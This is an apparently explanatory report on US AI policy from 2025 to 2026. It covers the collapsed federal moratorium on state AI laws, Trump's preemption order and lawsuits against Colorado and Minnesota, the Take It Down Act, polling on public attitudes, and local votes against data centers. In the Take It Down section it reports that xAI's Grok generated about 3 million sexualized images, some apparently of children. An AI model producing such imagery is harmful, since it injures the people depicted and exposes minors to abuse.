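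Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was worried about children and musicians, whose voices Tennessee law protects from AI imitation. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on child online safety and on people's names and likenesses. But the exemption covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company that found a child safety law expensive could have argued in court that the burden was disproportionate and the moratorium applied. Child safety groups and populist conservatives attacked the compromise, and Blackburn abandoned it the next day.

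Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Cruz voted with the majority.

The moratorium faced broad and well-organized opposition. Congress had received letters against it from 40 state attorneys general, 260 state legislators from all 50 states, and 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, used Steve Bannon's podcast to urge listeners to call their senators.

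Opponents of the moratorium had public support, outnumbering its supporters by about three to one in a poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. But most voters had probably never heard of the moratorium, so it is unlikely that 99 senators feared losing their seats over it. The narrow margin for the budget bill mattered more. Republicans held 53 seats and passed the whole bill later that day only with Vance's tie-breaking vote, so a few objectors in the party could threaten it. Once Blackburn had left the deal, the moratorium's remaining supporters had little reason to go on record for an unpopular measure that was going to fail.

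This sequence fits the theory of quiet politics fairly well. The provision passed the House before even some of the members who voted for it had noticed it, and it failed when opponents forced senators to defend it in public. Those opponents, though, were mainly state officials, advocacy groups and conservative activists.

In November, Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and House leaders tried to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill. They gave up in early December after objections from both parties.

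### The order of December 11, 2025

Trump then acted without Congress. His Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), gave six main instructions. By June 22, 2026, only the Justice Department had met its deadline, according to a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF, 2026).

| Who | Instruction | Due | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
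| Justice Department | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | January 10, 2026 | Set up on January 9 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11 | Unpublished in late June |
| Commerce Department | Make listed states ineligible for leftover broadband money | March 11 | Postponed in March; guidance on part of the money in September |
| FTC | Explain when the ban on deception overrides state AI laws | March 11 | Draft published in July |
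| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list in late June |
| White House advisers | Recommend a preemption law to Congress | No date | Framework published in March |

Most of the plan depended on the Commerce Department's list of state laws, which would be used to choose which laws the Justice Department challenged in court and which states lost money. The order names only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. According to Bullock, a draft leaked in November also criticized California's frontier AI law and dismissed catastrophic risk as "purely speculative", but the final version left this out.

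The order exempts state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI, but only from the bill the White House would recommend. It does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one.

### Suing the states

The order suggested arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress hasn't legislated. Bullock considers this argument weak. In a 2023 case about California's rules for pork, the Supreme Court held that state laws burdening interstate commerce are generally valid unless they discriminate against other states' businesses, which the main AI laws don't. Under an older test, a law is invalid if its burden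 on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefit. To strike down a safety law on that basis, a judge would have to find its benefits too small, a decision courts usually leave to legislatures. Several justices in the pork case wanted to keep the older test, so the argument isn't hopeless.

The order also suggests that existing federal regulations already preempt state AI laws, but few such regulations exist, and the administration had reduced its basis for preemption by repealing federal AI rules.

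Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. This was the department's first intervention in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection rather than either of the arguments above (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It argued that holding companies liable for unintended disparities between groups would push them to discriminate by race or sex, and that the law's exemption for tools meant to increase diversity openly allowed such discrimination.

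Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement of the state's AI law, and a magistrate judge made the pause official on April 27 at the joint request of all sides, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The judge did not rule on whether the law was constitutional, so WLF overstates what happened when it reports that a court fully blocked the law and counts Colorado as the task force's first victory. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one. The lawsuit may have hurried legislators along, but the governor and the attorney general had both criticized the law long before, and the state had already postponed it.

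Minnesota banned AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, with 197 legislators in favor and one against. xAI sued in July, days before the ban took effect. The Justice Department filed a statement arguing that the ban went further than federal law, but took no position on whether the judge should block the ban, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

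In a preliminary ruling on September 4, the judge refused to suspend the ban while the case continues. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes the judge's finding that the public interest favored the state "steeply". The judge added that a company truly afraid of irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue.

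In November the Justice Department announced a task force with a different purpose, to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

### Withholding broadband money

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program in 2021, with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. After the Trump administration made the construction plans cheaper, about $21 billion remained. The order directed the Commerce Department to withhold the leftover money from states with "onerous" AI laws "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

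The main objection is that Congress divided the money among the states by formula and did not authorize the department to withhold it over an unrelated policy. To connect the two, the order states that differing AI laws could undermine broadband construction. Bullock finds this implausible because requiring AI companies to publish safety plans has no obvious effect on laying cable. In November 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island struck down a similar attempt to make transportation grants depend on help with immigration enforcement.

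States would still have a difficult case. The broadband statute exempts the program's decisions from the usual law on arbitrary agency action, and in suits brought under the statute, courts can overturn those decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid that limit by arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Even if they won, the lawsuit could hold up the money for years.

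The Commerce Department has so far mostly delayed. In March it postponed guidance on the non-deployment funds, including which states might be ineligible for them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On September 3 it directed some of the money to homes and businesses still without service, but Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that further guidance was not imminent. States were still waiting at the end of the month, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The delay has held up money for states whether or not they regulate AI, so it is a weaker threat against any particular law.

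California's response to a different condition of the program suggests how a large state might react. It accepted $1.4 billion while promising to uphold its net neutrality laws, which the program's terms forbid (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*).

### Preemption by agency

The FCC has the weaker claim to preempt state AI laws, because its powers under the Communications Act don't extend to AI models. Lawrence Spiwak, whom Bullock quotes, strongly supports preemption but called the attempt to stretch the act this far "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

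The FTC has authority over deceptive business practices, and in July 2026 it published a draft policy arguing that this authority preempts some state AI laws. Suppose a developer adjusts a hiring tool to recommend more older applicants because it fears liability under a state discrimination law. The FTC's theory is that employers expect the tool to pick the best candidates by the criteria they set, so an undisclosed adjustment deceives them. Under this theory, federal law would preempt a state law that requires such deception.

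The claim that the state requires deception is weak because the developer could obey both laws by telling employers about the adjustment. The FTC accepts that honest disclosure can protect a company, although Arnold & Porter note that a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. The agency might instead argue that state laws make hidden adjustments more likely and so obstruct the purpose of the FTC Act. Bullock knew of no case in which the FTC had used the act to override a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

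Two digital rights groups asked the FTC to withdraw the draft. EPIC (2026) argued that complying with a consumer protection law is not deception. EFF (2026) objected on First Amendment grounds that the FTC would decide which AI answers were accurate enough. Stateline pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the discrimination provision that the FTC criticized, though the draft also objects to the replacement law.

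An FTC policy statement cannot preempt state law unless a court accepts its reasoning. But companies would learn from it what the FTC might sue them for, and the law firm Arnold & Porter warns that any perceived ideological bias in an AI system could prompt an inquiry. An order meant to free AI companies from regulation could therefore expose them to more federal enforcement.

### Pressure on Republican states

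The administration had more success with informal pressure. In Utah, a bill modeled on California's and New York's frontier AI laws stalled after the White House sent legislators a one-sentence memo saying it was "categorically opposed". In Florida, the House refused to advance an AI bill from Governor Ron DeSantis, and its speaker said Trump had made clear that the federal government should be in charge. DeSantis replied that the federal government wasn't acting. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) describes both cases and reports that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Party loyalty seems to have stopped more state regulation than the order's legal provisions did, but only where Republicans controlled the legislature.

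### The case for one national standard

A developer normally trains one model for the whole country. If California dictates how to test it, the rules also affect people in Ohio, who cannot vote in California. Complying with fifty sets of definitions and reporting forms also costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. Supporters of preemption add that slowing American developers would help China.

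Some Democrats found at least part of this argument persuasive. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's AI law and later backed broad federal preemption to get rid of it. In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). That request does not necessarily mean they would agree to give up state rules.

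The argument is strongest for rules on how companies build and test models. It is weaker for rules on how employers or landlords use AI, because they already deal with hiring and housing laws that differ by state. The concern about small companies applies less to laws aimed at the developers of the largest models.

A national standard needs a federal rule, and the 2025 moratorium contained none. The framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 went somewhat further by asking Congress to legislate on children's safety, intellectual property and free speech. It also asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", and it opposed creating a new federal regulator for AI. Bullock observes that federal AI policy is much more popular than blocking state policy, which gives advocates of preemption a reason to call preemption a "federal framework". The White House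 framework is not binding, and a law based on it would need 60 votes in the Senate. In June, members of both parties opposed a bipartisan House draft that would have preempted only state rules on model development, for three years.

### The Take It Down Act

Trump signed one binding statute that covers AI, the Take It Down Act, on May 19, 2025. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Offenders can go to prison for up to two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Justice Department prosecutes the crimes, and the FTC can seek civil penalties from platforms that ignore requests.

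The Senate passed the Take It Down Act without a recorded vote, a procedure any single senator could have blocked, and the House passed it 409 to 2. Its sponsors were Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Teenage victims of fake nudes had campaigned for it, and First Lady Melania Trump lobbied for it in person. Public anger helped, as did the lack of a wealthy opponent. Meta, Google, TikTok and X supported the bill, which placed little burden on them and did not restrict how anyone builds AI. It also had no broad preemption clause for Congress to fight over.

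Civil liberties groups warned that platforms would delete lawful images to meet the Take It Down Act's 48-hour removal deadline, especially since the act has no specific penalty for false requests. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which had campaigned for years to make it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, opposed the removal system for similar reasons and feared that officials would enforce it selectively.

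The act punishes people who publish the images and regulates sites that host them, but unlike Minnesota's ban, it does not forbid companies to offer tools that make them. Minnesota's attorney general cites an estimate that xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, in the first 11 days after xAI added an image editing feature.

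## How American opinion of AI changed, 2022–2026

Most Americans were already uneasy about AI when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. On the longest-running poll question, concern jumped in 2023 and has barely changed since. Later, the mix of people who were worried changed, and so did how much the issue mattered to them.

### A jump in 2023, then a plateau

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The percentages below come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

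| Survey | Adults surveyed | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
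| June 2026 | 3,488 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

The December 2022 survey took place about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next eight months millions of people tried a chatbot, and prominent researchers and executives warned that AI could cause human extinction. Pew's question can't distinguish the effect of trying chatbots from the effect of the warnings.

Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023 because it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64.

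A second series, from Gallup and Bentley University, shows a different pattern. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The two series show a similar trend among young adults, though. In Gallup's polls, the share of adults under 30 who saw more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

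Neither series rose in 2025 after Trump revoked Biden's order, although the thermostat model might predict a rise. This is weak evidence against the model, since both questions are about AI, not regulation, and probably few voters noticed the repeal.

The importance Americans place on AI as an issue rose later, from almost nothing. The share naming AI as a policy priority more than doubled between December 2025 and September 2026. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in January 2026, but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. Few people name AI when interviewers offer no list of issues. Gallup (2026) asks people every month to name the country's most important problem, and from January to July 2026 "advancement of computers/technology" never got more than 1%. Gallup has no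 separate category for AI, and it may count someone who fears losing a job to AI under unemployment.

### Party, age, sex and income

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats from 2021 until the gap closed in mid-2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). By the fall of 2026, Democrats were clearly more negative. In an October poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Although no poll here tests it directly, the obvious explanation is that voters took their cue from Trump, who had embraced the industry and called warnings about AI a "hoax".

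The parties are closer on regulation. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll from early October in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI.

Young adults use AI the most and are among those who dislike it most. AInauten's *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a summary of a February Pew survey, reports that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots and 48% expect AI to affect society negatively. Worry about jobs is probably part of the reason. Gallup found that the share of this age group expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year.

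Women are somewhat more negative about AI than men. Blue Rose found men optimistic about its future development by 48% to 39%, while women were pessimistic by 43% to 40%. Income seems to matter less, since majorities at every income level told the ABC pollsters there was a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs.

### What people fear

Job loss is the top concern about AI in most polls, but fewer people worry about their own household or job than about jobs nationally. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years. In June, 53% worried that AI could put someone in their own household out of work, and Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that this share was fairly even across age, gender and education. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports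 that 27% of workers worried that technology would make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year. The lower level of personal worry may help explain why AI still trails grocery prices as a voting issue.

Other fears are common. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 62% a high risk of people losing the ability to make decisions without it, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which used milder wording about loss of control, 62% of voters worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The report also says 56% wanted to limit construction of data centers, which people blame for higher electricity bills.

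Worry about children is harder to rank because pollsters who asked about it rarely compared it with other concerns. In December 2025, 63% of voters agreed that AI would expose young people to harmful content online, according to the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted for the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies.

### AI populism

Many of these fears are also about who owns the technology. Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers Silicon Valley, uses the term "AI populism" for the view that AI is a wealthy elite's project that ordinary people never asked for and should resist. People can hold this view without believing that AI is especially powerful. They need only think that billionaires are forcing it on everyone else and will keep the profits.

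Blue Rose, which tests messages for Democrats, found in December 2025 that 64% of Americans said things in the country were rigged for the elite. In March 2026, 55% thought technology companies should not be able to make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates, while 24% thought they should profit as much as the market allows. Trump voters leaned the same way, by 46% to 30%. Blue Rose also reports that videos with a populist message about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One of the AI videos told viewers that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, so the tests may partly measure how people react to an extreme forecast.

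Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon have both called for federal action on AI, but populists in the two parties may not want the same law. In the ABC poll, 66% of Democrats saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, compared with 36% of Republicans. A tax on AI profits would appeal much more to Democrats than to Republicans. The parties divided over speech in a similar way during the techlash.

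### What people want from government

The fall polls leave little doubt that the public wants more oversight than it has. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reported that in September, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. People thought, by 73% to 23%, that it was more important for the country to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

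In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or not taking them seriously at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Interviewing began the day after Trump announced voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. Nobody had asked the question just before the announcement, so the poll can't show whether it reassured anyone, but most voters were dissatisfied with the government's response afterward.

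Voters are much less sure who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In February, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly, according to University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact*.

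Neither party has won over voters on AI yet. In a late-September AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

### Boycotts, protests and violence

Only a small part of this unease has turned into organized action. The most effective early case was the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which lasted 148 days and was partly over AI. The writers won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI. Their union can enforce that rule, but it doesn't bind AI developers.

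The QuitGPT campaign of early 2026 urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. It began after news that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump, and it grew when OpenAI agreed at the end of February to supply AI to the Pentagon. One market research firm estimated that daily removals of the ChatGPT app in the United States roughly quadrupled overnight. The organizers claimed more than a million participants, a figure outsiders can't check. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time. Many of those who left seem to have switched to Claude, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The boycott therefore punished one company for its politics without reducing AI use much, and it created no legal duty.

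Street protests have been small. On March 21, 2026, demonstrators rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and marched to xAI's office, calling for a pause in AI development.

A few people have turned to violence. In April 2026 a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt, and the police arrested a suspect. Days earlier, someone had fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councilor who supported a data center, and left a note opposing data centers. Crowds have also burned Waymo's driverless taxis, in San Francisco in 2024 and in Los Angeles in 2025, but the Los Angeles fires happened during protests over immigration raids and may have had little to do with AI. Incidents this rare provide almost no evidence about the tens of millions of people who tell pollsters they are worried. The attacks could still affect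 policy, for example by making officials more cautious about approving a data center or by discrediting peaceful critics.

### How far to trust the numbers

The share of Americans who view AI negatively depends heavily on how a pollster words the question and which answers it offers. ABC gave people a choice between good and bad for society, and 57% chose bad. A few weeks earlier, when Reuters/Ipsos let people say they weren't sure, 39% called AI's impact negative and 11% positive. In a single Blue Rose report, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society, but 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic about its "future development".

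Answers to questions about the speed of AI are more stable. The share saying AI is moving too fast was 63% in February 2026 in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 57% in Blue Rose's March survey, 71% in a May YouGov poll (2026) and 64% in the AP-NORC survey. The wording varied, so these figures can't be read as a trend, but a majority in all four surveys said AI was moving too fast.

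Agreement bias may also have inflated support in the Tech Oversight Project's poll, which asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with statements. Some people agree with almost any statement an interviewer reads out. In that poll, 69% agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities. Pew got a similar result, 71%, in June 2026 with a question that also offered "more jobs" and "not much difference" as answers. The bias therefore looks small on jobs, but there is no similar comparison for the result on children.

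Mentioning AI may also make people more worried. Blue Rose found that 56% were concerned about themselves or a relative losing a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about a job loss in that period for any reason. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about losing a job to AI should also be concerned about losing one for any reason.

People can use AI more and still sincerely dislike it. According to AInauten, 49% of adults used chatbots in early 2026, up from 33% in 2024. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally, even though most thought it bad for society. A student, for example, can find a chatbot useful for an essay and still expect AI to take the job they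 are studying for.

### Whether critics and the press created the mood

Some people in the industry think critics persuaded the public to turn against AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained in January 2026 that respected figures had done damage by spreading a "doomer" narrative. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to win regulations that would hurt its competitors.

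Nobody has experienced human extinction, so people who fear that AI will cause it must have got the idea from someone else, and concern did jump in the months when such warnings filled the news. But many of the warnings came from AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the best-known statement on extinction risk in May 2023. In September 2026, according to Lange, 69% of Americans had followed coverage of leading AI companies' own calls for slower development. The young adults who use chatbots most have also soured on AI fastest, so it is hard to attribute that shift to people who know AI only from headlines.

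Blue Rose found that 67% of respondents distrusted government and technology industry leaders who said AI would not cause widespread job losses.

Ignorance does not seem to explain the public's wariness of AI, since experts were about as likely to worry that the government would regulate it too little. In 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts, most of whom it found through conference programs. The experts were far more hopeful: 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 39% expected it to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 64% of the public. But when Pew asked whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough, 56% of the experts and 58% of the public said not far enough.

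## Local opposition to data centers, 2024–2026

Anger at the AI industry has produced laws fastest in towns and counties. A developer usually needs local officials' permission to build a data center, and a majority on a town council may be only three or four people.

### Who can stop a project

Zoning is usually the first obstacle. Developers often choose farmland, so they have to ask the council to rezone it. The council can refuse, or it can change the zoning code itself. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* describes how residents of Peculiar, Missouri, organized against a $1.5 billion proposal under the name "Don't Dump Data in Peculiar". In October 2024 the town removed data centers from its zoning ordinance.

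A project may also need environmental permits, a tax deal and a connection to the power grid. State utility commissions decide what a data center's owner pays for power and how much other customers pay toward new lines and substations. They generally don't decide where the data center is built.

Voters can overrule a council by referendum, but only where state law and the local charter allow it. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that opponents in Independence, Missouri, petitioned against a tax incentive for a data center and sued when the city refused to accept a referendum. A judge ruled for the city on March 25, 2026. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the properties. Residents can also replace council members. In November 2024, residents of Warrenton, Virginia, voted out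 every member who had supported an Amazon data center.

### How many projects opposition has stopped

The most widely quoted numbers come from Data Center Watch, a tracker that collects cases from local news, government filings, petitions and social media. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* reports that local opposition blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth at least $156 billion in 2025, although it also gives the total as $152 billion. Its *Q1 2026* reports that opposition disrupted 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, which the tracker called a structural shift and not a temporary spike. The total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion the next quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

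A few very large proposals account for most of the dollar totals. In its first report, covering about two years up to March 2025, Data Center Watch counted $18 billion of blocked projects. Of that, $14 billion was a single plan by the developer Tract near Phoenix. Tract withdrew the plan in May 2024 and by August had announced a similar project in the same area, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch still counts the first plan as blocked because it treats a new proposal at a nearby site as a separate project.

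The looser category, "delayed", includes a $3 billion project in Powhatan County, Virginia, that the county approved in October 2024 after deferring it for about three months. Data Center Watch itself warns against attributing delays to opposition alone, since power supply, incentives and the market also matter. It also has a commercial interest, because it sells detailed reports on political risk. The security firm 10a Labs runs the project and, according to Exponent (2025), funds it.

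Relae, another tracker, has a narrower count that better shows how often opponents win outright. It found that community pushback stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven projects a year earlier (cited in McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four with zoning bans. Developers withdrew the other five.

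### Wilmington, Ohio, from rezoning to referendum

In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned four parcels, about 546 acres in all, from rural residential to light industrial. A developer wanted to build a $6 billion data center there.

Opponents formed Wilmington Residents for Responsible Development and petitioned for a referendum on the rezoning. They needed 1,122 valid signatures, equal to 35% of the city's turnout in the last election for governor. On March 20 they filed 1,529. Under Ohio law, a valid petition suspends an ordinance until the vote, so the developer could not yet rely on the new zoning.

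*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that the developer's deal fell apart over the summer. On November 3 voters overturned all four rezonings anyway, by about 80%. The petition may have helped kill the deal by holding up the land for more than seven months, but there could have been other reasons. Because of the vote, the land keeps its old zoning, and nobody can build a data center on it unless the city changes the rules again.

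In Mason, Michigan, residents who thought a data center ordinance was too weak gathered signatures to overturn it. The council repealed the ordinance in March 2026 instead of sending it to the ballot. The mayor pointed out that the council could re-enact it at its next meeting.

### The November 3 ballot measures

Wilmington's four votes were part of a much larger defeat for data centers. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local measures on the November 3 ballot, and the side that wanted to limit data centers won 40.

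| Result | Type of measure | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved | Partial ban, in some cases only on large data centers | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved | Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved | Zoning for areas that had none | 2 | Ohio |
| Approved | Voter approval for certain large developments | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
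| Approved | Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
| Approved | Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected | Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected | Rezoning for data centers | 4 | Ohio (Wilmington) |
| Rejected | Permission to build in a designated area | 1 | Nevada |
| Rejected | Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio |
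| Rejected | Review requirement for large projects | 1 | North Dakota (Harwood) |

Lundry, who built a separate tracker, counts 47 measures and says the side favoring restrictions won 46 of them. That side received 73% of about 260,000 votes. His count differs from Bonatesta's partly because he includes seven Maine moratoriums and Bonatesta includes three.

Nine of the 40 results in Bonatesta's count have no legal force, and Ohio held more than half of the 41 votes. Residents often petitioned for these measures because they were already angry about a project, so the towns were not a random sample. But a CBS News exit poll that Lundry cites found similar opposition elsewhere, with 76% of voters opposed to a data center in their community.

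Voters opposed data centers most strongly when voting on a specific project. The restrictive side averaged 79% in those votes, but only 51% on five procedural measures that didn't mention data centers.

One of those five was in Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people and the only place where supporters of restrictions lost. The measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). Voters rejected it 325 to 105. It would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital was already building in the town, and the mayor, who opposed the measure, denied that the vote was simply a referendum on data centers.

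Not all of Harwood's residents were content. *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the mayor signed a confidentiality agreement with Applied Digital in July 2025. The measure's leading supporter said residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began that September. Applied Digital said it holds more public meetings than the law requires. *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026) reports that the measure's supporters blamed its defeat largely on a campaign against it.

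Opposition crosses party lines. In the CBS poll, 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. A measure against one can pass comfortably in a Republican town if six in ten Republicans support it. Data Center Watch's first report found that Republicans made up 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts. Republicans tended to object to tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats talked more about the environment, but unlike the arguments over Section 230, these complaints lead both parties to vote the same way.

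### Bills, water, jobs and taxes

Many opponents of data centers are mainly worried about something other than AI. Lundry reports that in a pre-election survey paid for by OpenAI, 23% of voters named higher electricity bills as their top worry about data centers, while 15% named harms from AI.

The evidence on electricity bills is mixed. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases, because utilities could spread the fixed costs of the grid over more sales. This works while the grid has spare capacity, but PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, has been running short. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in future years, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. Its independent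 market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost of the 2024 auction to data centers.

Virginia has more data centers than any other state. In 2024, its legislature's audit commission found that they were then paying their share of electricity costs, but that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's bill by 2040. These findings support residents' worries about future bills more than the claim that data centers caused every past increase.

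Data centers' water use is mostly a local problem. The Berkeley laboratory estimated that American data centers used about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, less than the country's public water systems supply in a day. Most of the Virginia centers used no more water than a large office building, but a few used far more, and a center like that could strain the supply of a small or dry town.

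Permanent jobs are a weak argument for data centers. A typical Virginia data center employs up to 1,500 people during construction and about 50 afterward. Tax revenue is a much stronger argument. In the Virginia localities the commission examined, data centers supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue, which can pay for schools or keep property taxes down. State budgets benefit less. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost $928 million in fiscal year 2023, and the research group Good Jobs First estimates that the Texas exemption costs about $3.3 billion (cited in Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

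### State moratoriums and electricity rates

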